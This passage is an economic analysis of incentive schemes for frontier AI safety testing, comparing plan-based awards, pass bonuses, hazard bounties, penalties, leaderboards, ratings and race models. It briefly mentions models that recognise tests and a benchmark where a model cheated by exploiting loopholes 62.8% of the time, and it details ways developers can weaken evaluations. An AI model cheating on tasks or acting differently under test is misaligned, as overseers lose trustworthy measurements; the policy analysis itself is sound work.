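The regulator could hardly have ignored the new evidence, but a company that expects such reversals will value the agreement less. A sponsor of AI evaluations can avoid this problem by paying the developer for following the plan without calling the model safe, as the previous section suggested for models that recognise a test.

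Approval rates can't show whether these agreements improve trials, because companies choose when to ask for one. They may ask when a design is unusual and they fear the FDA will reject it, or when they have enough money and experience to run an excellent trial anyway.

### Would the same approach work for AI developers?

A scientist's main reward for a study is publication, which the journal controls. Suppose an article is worth 10 to its author, and an ordinary journal would have a 90% chance of accepting it if the result is positive and a 30% chance if it is null. A positive result is then worth 9 and a null result 3, which gives the author a reason to prefer analyses that produce positive results. In-principle acceptance removes that reason by making both results worth 10.

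An AI developer's main reward comes from selling the model. A sponsor can add a payment that doesn't depend on the test results, but the income from sales still depends on them. The developer is most tempted to explain away a worrying score, rather than act on it, when the case is borderline.

To see how large the temptation can be, suppose that acting on the score costs the developer 60 and society 50, as before, whether or not the hazard is real. Dismissing the score costs the developer 100 and society 150 if the hazard is real, and nothing if it isn't.

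| Chance that the hazard is real | Developer's expected cost of dismissing the score | Society's expected cost of dismissing it | Cheaper for the developer | Cheaper for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 30 | Dismiss | Dismiss |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | Dismiss | Act |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | Dismiss | Act |
| 70% | 70 | 105 | Act | Act |

Society is better off if the developer acts whenever the chance is above one in three, but the developer would rather dismiss the score unless the chance is above 60%. Suppose its plan required it to act, and it were certain to lose an award of 3.6 if it didn't. This would lower the developer's threshold only from 60% to about 56%. Lowering it to one in three would take an award of about 26.7, more than seven times what is needed to pay for the extra testing. A promise that works well on scientists could therefore persuade a developer to test thoroughly but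 still fail to make it act on an unwelcome result.

The two groups also hope for opposite results. Scientists usually want to find an effect, which at least pushes them to run studies large enough to detect one. Developers have no similar incentive, because they hope to find no hazard and a test with too few runs is more likely to find none. Judges of AI plans would therefore have to look especially hard at sample sizes and elicitation.

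For the same reason, a good scheme for AI developers should lead them to find more hazards, whereas Registered Reports lowered the share of positive results. In the numerical example, raising r from 0.4 to 1 increases the number of hazardous models that developers catch from 8 to 20 per 100. The medical studies provide little evidence on whether fixing a plan in advance helps to reveal harm, because only two trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample found significant harm on their main outcome, one before 2000 and one afterwards.

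Time is a more practical obstacle. A drug trial can last for years, so a company loses little by waiting 45 days for the FDA's answer, but Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. If each day of delay cost the developer in the numerical example 0.1, a 45-day review would cost it 4.5, more than the award of 3.6. An AI sponsor would have to review plans within days or start while the model is still in training. It could also approve a standard plan once and let developers reuse it, with new questions, for several models. This would save time but give the judges fewer chances to improve a plan for a particular model.

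A clinical trial also has an obvious deadline for registration, which is when the first patient receives treatment. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, point out that research on natural language processing has no such deadline. Experiments are quick and mostly use existing data, so researchers can explore first and register only the ideas that worked. As the previous section explained, a developer can do the same with its own model.

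Machine-learning researchers have as many choices to exploit as psychologists do. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be right almost 100% of the time, mainly because so few posts are. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had tried both could publish only the first. Hofman and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers to use a preregistration form in a practice exercise and interviewed them. Several might have overstated their model's accuracy if they hadn't kept to their preregistered plan. This is the closest evidence to AI testing, but it comes from a small study of people who had no money at stake.

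Early criticism seems the benefit most likely to carry over from science to AI safety testing, because it can help a developer as much as a psychologist, whatever result they hope for. The large fall in positive results is a less reliable guide to how AI developers would respond, because it depended on a promise to publish whatever the result, which removed most of the scientist's reason to prefer one result over another.

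A sponsor could improve on science's record by testing its scheme in an experiment from the start. There are too few frontier developers to divide into two groups, but each releases several models and tests each one for several hazards. If five developers each submitted plans to test four models for three hazards, there would be 60 plans, slightly more than the number of trials in Kaplan and Irvin's study. The sponsor could draw lots to decide which of the 60 tests would qualify for an award. Outsiders could then train a known dangerous ability into a copy of each model and see which tests found it. If developers used what they learned from the rewarded tests to improve the others, the comparison would understate the scheme's benefit.

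## Rewards tied to results, compared with rewards for plans

A sponsor that pays for results can wait for the outcome and doesn't have to judge plans. Three such incentives are a bonus for passing, a bounty for finding hazards and a penalty for harm after release. In the numerical example, they have very different effects, and the bonus for passing makes testing worse.

### Three result-based rewards in the numerical example

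Without a reward, the developer chooses r = 0.4, because finding a hazard costs it 60 and missing one costs it 100. Suppose a sponsor offers a pass bonus, V, whenever the evaluation reports no serious hazard. Testing finds a hazard with probability p·r, so the developer's expected payoff becomes:

−10r² − p·r·B − p(1 − r)·L + V(1 − p·r)

Each hazard the developer finds now costs it the bonus, V, as well as the usual 60. This lowers the value of extra testing from 8 to 8 − 0.2V per unit of r, so the developer chooses r = 0.4 − V/100. A bonus of 10 lowers r from 0.4 to 0.3 and raises the number of models released with an undetected hazard from 12 to 14 per 100 models. With a bonus of 40, the developer stops testing, and the sponsor pays 40 for every model, including the 20 in 100 that are hazardous.

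A finding bounty, D, has the opposite effect and raises rigour, r. It adds p·r·D to the developer's payoff, so r = 0.4 + D/100, and a bounty of 60 brings the developer to r = 1. One model in five has a hazard, so the expected cost to the sponsor is 12 per model, more than three times the threshold award of 3.6 that achieves the same rigour. The payment also depends heavily on luck, since on average one in five developers that test perfectly receives 60 and the other four receive nothing.

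A government sponsor could instead penalize the developer for missing a hazard. The developer chooses r = p(L − B)/20, so a penalty of 60, on top of the 100 it already loses, raises L to 160 and r to 1. A developer that tests perfectly never pays the penalty, and the government pays nothing for the extra testing. But investigators have to trace the harm to the model, and the developer has to be able to pay. If investigators trace only half of all harms, a penalty of 60 raises r to only 0.7, and the government would have to double the penalty to raise r to 1.

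### Preventing hazards in the first place

A developer can also make a hazard less likely, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. If this halved the chance from 0.2 to 0.1, the developer's expected cost without any reward would fall from 18.4 to 9.6, so it would be willing to spend up to 8.8 on the filtering.

Suppose the developer has committed to a plan with r = 1 in return for a threshold award. Filtering the data then saves it 6, by lowering its expected cost before the award from 22 to 16. The award does not reduce this saving, because the sponsor pays the same amount however many hazards the model has. The saving is smaller than 8.8 only because better testing has replaced some expensive accidents with cheaper repairs. With the same test, filtering saves society 5, so the developer still has enough reason to filter whenever doing so is worthwhile for society.

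The finding bounty of 60 removes most of this motive because it refunds everything the developer loses when it finds a hazard. A developer that tests perfectly has an expected cost of 10 whether its models are usually safe or usually dangerous. Filtering the data could save it 2.5, but only if it then tested less. The developer would therefore pay 4 to filter the data under the plan award but not under the bounty. If the bounty were above 60, the developer would profit from every hazard it found.

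A pass bonus, by contrast, strengthens the motive to build a safer model, and it becomes useful once something else has set how rigorous the tests are. Suppose an independent body runs the tests, and the best available test finds 70% of hazards. Halving the chance of a hazard then saves society 8.0 but saves the developer only 7.2, because outsiders bear part of the damage from hazards the test misses. A pass bonus of about 11 makes up the difference, since the safer model passes 93% of the time instead of 86%.

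If the developer runs the tests itself under an approved plan, the same bonus makes cheating more attractive. Secretly returning to its preferred level of rigour would save it 1.7, compared with 0.9 without the bonus. The sponsor would need stricter audits before it could safely add a pass bonus to a plan-based reward.

### If developers can hide what they find

So far, the developers in this example have reported honestly. A developer that can repair a hazard quietly and report a pass avoids the bad publicity and keeps the bonus. Since the developer collects the bonus whatever it finds, the bonus no longer discourages testing, and r is 0.5. But every model is reported as passing, so the sponsor learns nothing from the results.

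Concealment is more dangerous when outsiders would notice the repair, perhaps because the repair would delay the release by months. The developer can then either report the hazard, which costs it 60 plus the lost bonus, or release the model without the repair, which costs it 100. If the bonus is above 40, the developer does better by releasing a model it knows to be hazardous.

A bounty for finding hazards tempts developers to exaggerate or invent them. If an invented hazard costs the developer nothing to repair and 10 in bad publicity, a bounty of 60 leaves a profit of 50. The sponsor would have to confirm that each reported hazard is real and serious, which may take as much expertise as judging a plan. A penalty for harm gives the developer a reason to destroy or withhold evidence that its model was involved.

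A plan-based reward adds no reason to lie in either direction, though the developer may still want to avoid bad publicity and delay.

### Why economists are wary of paying for results

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström studied how to pay someone whose effort the employer can't see. He showed that adding a measure to the contract is worthwhile only if it gives information about effort that the existing measures don't, because otherwise it just makes the worker's pay depend more on luck.

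Test results give little information about rigour. Suppose a sponsor thinks a developer is equally likely to have tested at r = 1 or at r = 0.4. A developer reports a pass 80% of the time at r = 1 and 92% of the time at r = 0.4. A pass therefore lowers the chance that the developer tested at r = 1 from 50% to about 47%, while a found hazard raises it to about 71%. A bonus for passing rewards the result that is slightly more typical of weak testing.

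Findings are better evidence of effort, but they also depend on how safe the model is. A developer that tests perfectly, and whose models each have only a 5% chance of a hazard, will find hazards in 5 of every 100 models. The ordinary developer in the example finds them in 8. A bounty would pay more to the ordinary developer, even though that developer tests less thoroughly and its models are more dangerous.

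The plan and logs are more direct evidence than the results of how rigorously the developer tested. If they settle that question, the results add nothing to the answer. But the results are still evidence of how much the developer did to prevent hazards, so a bonus for passing makes more sense in that case.

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Paul Milgrom extended the theory to people with several tasks. When an employer can measure only some of the tasks, strong rewards for those draw effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed wage can be better than a bonus in such cases, even though it doesn't encourage effort on the measured task.

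Runs of a safety test are easy to count, but judging the quality of the elicitation takes an expert. A sponsor that paid by the run might therefore get 10,000 runs with a poor prompt. Plan-based rewards have the same weakness if judges mainly score what is easy to check on paper, which is an argument for keeping those rewards modest.

### Many private tests, one published score

The best-documented case of AI developers choosing which results to report concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors enter a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The ranking measures how much people like a model's answers, not how safe the model is, but a high position attracts attention and so works like a prize for results.

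*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. The developers could see each version's score and publish only the one they preferred.

A score depends on both the model's quality and who happened to vote, so the highest of several scores is more likely to be a lucky one. To see how much this matters, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, which they also entered, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

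LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so chance could explain the gap between the identical copies. That is true, but a developer that picks its highest score benefits from chance. With a margin of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

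The size of the advantage in practice is unclear. LMArena estimated it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it fades to zero as new users vote on the released model. A simulation by Singh and colleagues produced larger but inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the spread of scores in the simulation was an arbitrary choice. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

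Singh and colleagues also disagree with LMArena about fairness. They thought only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena replied that any developer could do so and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

New votes can remove the effect of luck, but they can't stop developers from choosing a version that is unusually good at pleasing voters. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a customised model, optimised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticised an early reply from the operators for skipping over the question of cherry-picking. He thought the rules encouraged companies to game the leaderboard.

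Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force in April 2026, still lets developers test several versions privately and see the results first. If a developer later releases one of them, the score stays preliminary until enough new users have voted. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

A sponsor that pays for safety results could retest the released model on new questions and publish the result of every official test. Singh and colleagues also suggest a public limit on how many private versions a developer can test at once, such as three.

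Developers can report selectively in subtler ways than dropping a score, and Staufer and colleagues warn that selective reporting can make even a rigorous evaluation misleading. On their scale from 0 to 2, the average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so a company can be far more open about one model than about another.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

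A developer may also earn a reward for safety by training a more capable model, which it would have done anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title as a term for presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety.

They tested how easily this could happen. They gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability, based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. To calculate it, they used principal component analysis, which finds the one combination of benchmark scores along which the models differ most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether the models that ranked high on this score also ranked high on well-known safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0% that they were unrelated.

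MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations meant to measure how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general ability. For Chatbot Arena, the correlation was 62.1%. The general-ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two measures of "alignment" were about as closely related to general ability as another test of general ability would be. Both were also closely related to the computing power used in training.

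A benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful. More capable models may cause fewer accidents, and a customer who wants a reliable model has no reason to care why it is reliable. But a sponsor that paid for these scores would largely be paying companies to build bigger models, which could also do more damage if misused. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningless test could also have a low correlation. They say anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with general ability. A sponsor could go further and compare each model only with others of similar ability.

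Their models are now old, and benchmarks have changed since 2024. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper by Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), repeats the concern but relies on the earlier evidence, so it doesn't show how common the problem is today.

Safety research has also tended to favour work that makes products more useful. Of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues examined, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, more than three times the share about safety evaluations. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. The count leaves out unpublished work, but it fits what Holmström and Milgrom would expect from companies with strong commercial rewards for making products more useful and weak rewards for evaluating their safety.

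### Weak tests where a low score is convenient

Developers want a high score on most benchmarks, so they have good reason to elicit their model's full abilities. On a test of dangerous abilities they usually hope for a low score, and a bonus for passing would give them another reason to want one. In the third section, a well-designed test had a 61% chance of finding a hazard, and poor elicitation cut this to 8%. For a model with a 20% chance of having a hazard, poor elicitation would save money and raise the chance of earning the bonus from 88% to 98%.

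Developers can lower a score without doing anything that looks improper, for example by testing the model with its safeguards on, so that it refuses the dangerous questions. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported tests either with safeguards or without them, but not both. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, while Google had reported only on the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards.

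To show why both matter, they ran two tests on four models. The first used harmless questions to estimate how much each model knew about dangerous chemistry, and the second used requests that somebody planning a chemical weapon might send. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A company that reported only the second test for o1 would not tell readers what the model could do if somebody got past its safeguards.

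Those models are from 2024, and reporting has improved since, as OpenAI's two ways of counting refusals in Astra's biology test show.

A developer can also get a convenient result by running a small study. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed human uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others, and criticised them for inadequate samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. If 20% of volunteers succeed at a task without the model and 40% succeed with it, a study with 20 people in each group would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The developer could then truthfully report that it found no significant difference.

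Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers first decide what size of effect would be dangerous, then recruit enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. To claim that a model is safe, researchers would have to show that any effect is smaller than an agreed limit, because failing to find an effect would not be enough. Vaccaro and colleagues also want national AI safety institutes to review and register these studies confidentially before data collection begins. A reward for plans would need a similar procedure.

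None of this proves that any developer has deliberately tested its model badly. A developer may use a small sample because studies are expensive, and it may have good reasons to test the version that customers will use. But a pass bonus would pay the developer for these choices whatever its reasons.

### Company ratings

Ratings reward developers with reputation instead of money. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) says it aims to put reputational pressure on companies, to counterbalance competition that may reward profits over safety.

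Anthropic came first in the index with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment, the category closest to safety testing, because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Anthropic was also praised for strong elicitation. The index can therefore reward a developer for testing thoroughly even if the tests find something alarming, which a bonus for passing the tests can't do.

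However, only six of the 37 indicators concern risk assessment. The others cover matters such as governance, information sharing and current harms, so a company can raise its overall grade without testing any better. The Future of Life Institute lists changes that could improve each company's score with "relatively modest effort", such as stronger whistleblower protections at Meta and a published safety framework at Mistral. Both would be useful, but a company that cared mainly about its grade would start with whatever took the least effort.

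The index has had limited success so far. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development as they approached certain danger points. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions, while Anthropic kept its C+ and first place. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the ratings.

Companies can also refuse to take part. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey. Mistral, which publishes models that anyone can download and modify, said the framework didn't suit its approach.

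The AI safety start-up Gray Swan rates models on their measured behaviour rather than on developers' plans. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Rewarding a pass makes sense here because Gray Swan runs the tests, so a developer can't improve its score by testing less, although it could still train its models on similar tasks.

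The tracker also shows how much a company's results can depend on the choice of test. One benchmark measures how often attackers can take over a model with instructions hidden in the material it reads, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3%. Another measures how often models cheat on a task by exploiting loopholes, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. These are different models, but a sponsor that looked at only one benchmark could badly misjudge how safe a company's products are.

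### Bug bounties

A company's bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. The developer pays the bounty rather than receiving it, so it still has a financial reason to build a safer model. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks.

However, bug bounties can lead a developer to test less itself. Suppose the developer in the example invites outsiders to search its model before release, and they find half of the hazards that its own testing missed. If the developer kept r at 0.4, the two searches together would find 70% of hazards. But if it pays the outsiders 10 per hazard, a hazard that its own testing misses now costs it 70 if they find it and 100 if they don't, an average of 85 instead of 100. The developer therefore lowers r to 0.25, and the combined share falls to 62.5%. That is still much better than the 40% found without the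 bounty, so the bounty is worthwhile, but a sponsor should combine it with a minimum standard for the developer's own tests.

### The four rewards compared

The figures below assume that developers report honestly and follow their plans. Without a reward, the developer chooses r = 0.4 and would pay up to 8.8 to halve the chance of a hazard.

| Reward | Searching (r) | Reporting | Prevention: most the developer would pay to halve the chance of a hazard | Expected cost to the sponsor per model |
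|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass bonus of 10 | 0.3 | Rewards hiding hazards | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Finding bounty of 60 | 1 | Rewards exaggerating or inventing hazards | 2.5 | 12, plus checks that hazards are real |
| Penalty of 60 for harm after release | 1 | Rewards hiding the model's part in an accident | 8.5 | 0, plus the cost of tracing harm |
| Threshold award of 3.6 for a plan with r = 1 | 1 | Pays the same for good and bad news, but bad publicity still deters honesty | 6.0 | 3.6, plus judging and audits, and more if audits miss broken plans |

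## What changes when developers compete

The developer in the numerical example has had no rivals so far. A rival makes rigorous testing more expensive, because a developer that tests for longer may lose customers to one that releases first. Each developer then tests less, partly because it expects the other to do the same.

### Adding a rival

Suppose two identical developers each choose how rigorously to test. Testing still costs 10r², and each unit of rigour still saves the developer 8 in expected losses from missed hazards. But each unit beyond the rival's rigour now also costs it 8 in lost lead. If the developer chooses r and its rival chooses q, the developer's expected payoff is:

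−20 + 8r − 10r² − 8(r − q) = −20 − 10r² + 8q

The benefit of testing and the lost lead cancel out, which leaves only the cost of 10r². The developer therefore chooses r = 0 whatever its rival does. The rival does the same, so all 20 hazardous models in every 100 reach the public.

Both developers have a payoff of −20. If both tested at 0.4, neither would lose any lead and each payoff would rise by 1.6, to −18.4. But a developer that tests at 0.4 alone gets −21.6, and one that stops testing while its rival continues gets −16.8. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by defecting, although both would gain from cooperating.

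Any lead one developer loses goes to the other, so society's ideal is still r = 1. Moving from r = 0 to r = 1 costs a developer 10, so the threshold award for r = 1 is 10 per developer, up from 3.6 without a rival. The size of this award depends on how much the lead is worth.

| Lead lost per unit of extra rigour | Rigour without an award | Award needed for r = 1, per developer | Damage to outsiders that the award prevents |
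|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 8 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 14 | 10 |

At 8, a sponsor that counts its awards as a cost barely breaks even before paying judges or auditors. Letting evaluators start while the model is still in training would make the award cheaper, because testing would delay the release less.

The sponsor could also save money by making the two developers' commitments depend on each other. When both test at r = 1, neither loses any lead, and each has a payoff of −22 before the award, only 2 worse than if neither tested. If the contracts take effect only when both developers sign, an award slightly above 2 is enough. But once both have signed, secretly dropping to r = 0 would save a developer 10. Even if the sponsor catches every breach, it needs a penalty of at least 8 on top of the lost award. A third developer that refused to sign could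 also take the lead from both.

### One prize for the best plan

A sponsor could instead offer a single prize of 10 for the more rigorous of the two plans. We again assume that the judges can determine r from a plan and that developers follow their plans.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If both developers chose 0.5, either could win outright by choosing 0.51. If both chose 1, each would pay 10 for a half chance of winning 10, so either would do better by dropping out. If only one entered, it could win with almost no testing, and the other would have reason to enter and test slightly more. So in equilibrium, each developer chooses its rigour at random, so that its rival can't predict it.

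Let F(r) be the chance that a developer's rigour is at most r. A rival that chooses r wins with probability F(r), so its expected prize is 10F(r) and its testing costs 10r². It will randomise only if every level of rigour it might choose gives the same expected profit. Near r = 0 it almost never wins and spends almost nothing, so the expected profit at every level must be zero. So 10F(r) = 10r², which gives F(r) = r².

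The probability density is 2r, the derivative of r². Average rigour is the integral of r × 2r from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. The average of r² is 1/2, so each developer spends an average of 5 on testing, and together they spend the whole value of the prize on average.

Testing levels vary widely around the average. Each developer has a 16% chance of testing at less than 0.4, the level it would have chosen with no rival and no prize. A threshold award that costs the sponsor the same total produces slightly more testing on average and also guarantees a minimum level.

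| Offer to two developers | Total paid | Average rigour | Lowest possible rigour | Hazardous models released unnoticed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award of 10 each for r = 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Award of 5 each for r = 0.7 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 6 |
| Single prize of 10 | 10 | 0.67 | 0 | 6.7 |

The single prize produces less rigour for the same spending because the last units of rigour cost the most. Two developers who each test at a rigour of 0.7 spend less than one at 1 and one at 0.4, for the same total rigour.

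The prize works less well when more developers compete. With five developers, each has to beat four others, so F(r)⁴ = r² and F(r) is the square root of r. Average rigour falls to 1/3, and each developer has a 32% chance of testing at less than 0.1. The prize also works less well when testing costs some developers more than others. If it costs one of two developers twice as much, that developer doesn't test at all half the time, and its average rigour is only about 0.24. The other developer can then win with less testing, so its average falls from 0.67 to 0.47.

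A sponsor might still prefer the single prize if it doesn't know what testing costs. If testing cost both developers 20r² instead of 10r², an award of 5 for r = 0.7 would attract neither of them, because testing at that level would cost 9.8. The single prize would still produce an average rigour of 0.47. The prize also fixes the sponsor's budget in advance, and judges may find it easier to agree on which of two plans is better than on whether either is good enough.

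The prize also suits a sponsor that needs only one excellent plan, such as a new test method for everyone to copy. The better of the two entries has an average rigour of 0.8. A sponsor that knew the cost could get r = 1 by paying one developer 10, so the prize makes sense only if the sponsor doesn't know whom to pay or how much. For routine testing of every frontier model, the weakest plan matters as much as the best one, so the threshold award is better.

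### What the published race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, has no sponsor and only one winner. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that the project succeeds instead of ending in disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

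If no team knows anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. With a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With two teams, halving enmity removes the risk. Raising the maximum capability also helps, because a team then gains less from skimping on safety relative to skill.

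Information about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if the teams don't know any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader does the same to stay ahead of a close rival it can see. A sponsor that publishes the capability scores of unreleased models could therefore make a race more dangerous, even though the scores help the public.

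This result comes from a single race in which the teams can't make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. So secrecy may help if developers can't cooperate, but hurt if they are trying to.

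*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds rewards and sanctions to a race between two teams over many rounds. A safe team gives up a small part of its payoff and advances one step per round, while an unsafe team gives up nothing and, in the main example, advances 1.5 steps. A disaster can wipe out everything an unsafe team has won. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

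Two unsafe teams reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but they do better on average only if the chance of disaster is below one third, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. An unsafe team does better still against a safe one, because it takes the whole prize instead of sharing it. Imitation therefore favours unsafe development until the chance of disaster reaches about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, all teams would do better if all were safe, but most end up unsafe.

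The incentives in this model come from other teams. A safe team can reward another safe team by giving up some of its own speed to help it, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. In one example, the helper loses 1.5 in speed and the recipient gains 3. A team that gives such rewards can then compete successfully with unsafe teams once the chance of disaster is above about 44%, instead of 78%. Because the rewards increase speed, they make the race faster as well as safer. But few teams give them, since a safe team does better if it accepts help without returning it, a problem an outside sponsor wouldn't have.

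A safe team can also slow down an unsafe one, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to share research. Han and colleagues found that this can work even if the punisher loses as much speed as its rival, whereas a reward helps only if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. But punishment can lead to over-regulation. When the chance of disaster is below one third, punishment that slows its target a lot and the punisher only a little still drives out the faster teams, even though everyone in the model would gain from their speed. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

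That advice rests on the assumption that a disaster hurts only the team that caused it. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as a successful unsafe team gains, unsafe development would be worthwhile only when the risk of disaster was below about 17%, and sanctions would suppress useful innovation much less. The model also treats speed only as a benefit. If faster progress is itself dangerous, a reward that a developer can spend on more computing power could do harm.

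### Newer models and experiments

Developers may keep racing even if they fear a catastrophe that would harm them all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that if everyone suffers from the catastrophe no matter who causes it, the risk cancels out when a developer compares moving first with letting a rival do so. This reasoning applies less to testing, because a developer that finds a hazard in its own model removes that hazard even if its rival's model remains dangerous.

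*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three motives for racing: impatience, disregard for harm to others, and the desire to beat rivals. A plan-based reward covers the cost of testing but leaves all three motives in place. The paper also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

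Experiments suggest that people respond to a rival more than the two-developer example allows. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants reacted to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar race game, taken from Domingos and Han. A company advances by 1 in each safe round and by 1.5 in each unsafe round, but unsafe choices raise its risk of losing everything at the end. A race lasts nine rounds on average.

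If laggards take the most risks, a sponsor should worry most about developers that are a few months behind, which may also be the least willing to join a voluntary scheme. But the participants were playing a game, and companies may behave differently because they have lawyers and customers to consider.

Han and colleagues found that adding teams that start out safe and then copy their rival made no difference to cooperation in their model, because the final prize is so large that a rival's later retaliation hardly matters. Copying a rival works better in a contest that never ends, and Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also point out that a developer with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

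*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that most existing models assume the winner takes everything, and argues that AI development need not follow that pattern. In the numerical example, a smaller advantage from being first means a smaller loss of lead. If that advantage were 4 instead of 8, developers would still test at 0.2 without an award.

### Why a safety ranking can reward the weakest test

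A ranking by safety score is a contest decided by test results rather than test plans. If developers run their own tests, the ranking rewards weak testing, as a bonus for passing does, and one developer's weak test can also push a more careful rival down the list.

Suppose two developers each check a model for 20 possible hazards. The first has filtered its training data, so each hazard has a 10% probability of being present, and it tests at r = 1. It finds and reports two hazards on average and releases none. In the second developer's model, each hazard has a 20% probability of being present, and the developer tests at r = 0.4. On average, the model has four hazards, of which the developer finds and reports 1.6 and releases 2.4. A ranking that favors fewer reported hazards would usually put the second developer first, although its model started with twice as many hazards on average and still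 has some at release.

A prize for first place therefore discourages testing. In the original example with one possible hazard, suppose two developers compete for a prize of 10 and draw lots if they tie. Each extra 0.1 of rigour raises a developer's chance of finding a hazard by two percentage points and lowers its chance of winning by one point. The prize would reduce each developer's rigour from 0.4 to 0.35, even if neither developer lost any lead.

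No study appears to have measured whether a ranking has led an AI developer to test less. The Future of Life Institute's index partly avoids this risk because it also grades developers' testing. In its 2025 survey, the institute asked AI companies whether they had commissioned outside tests before release. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes, and said testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). These answers are self-reported and don't establish how good the tests were.

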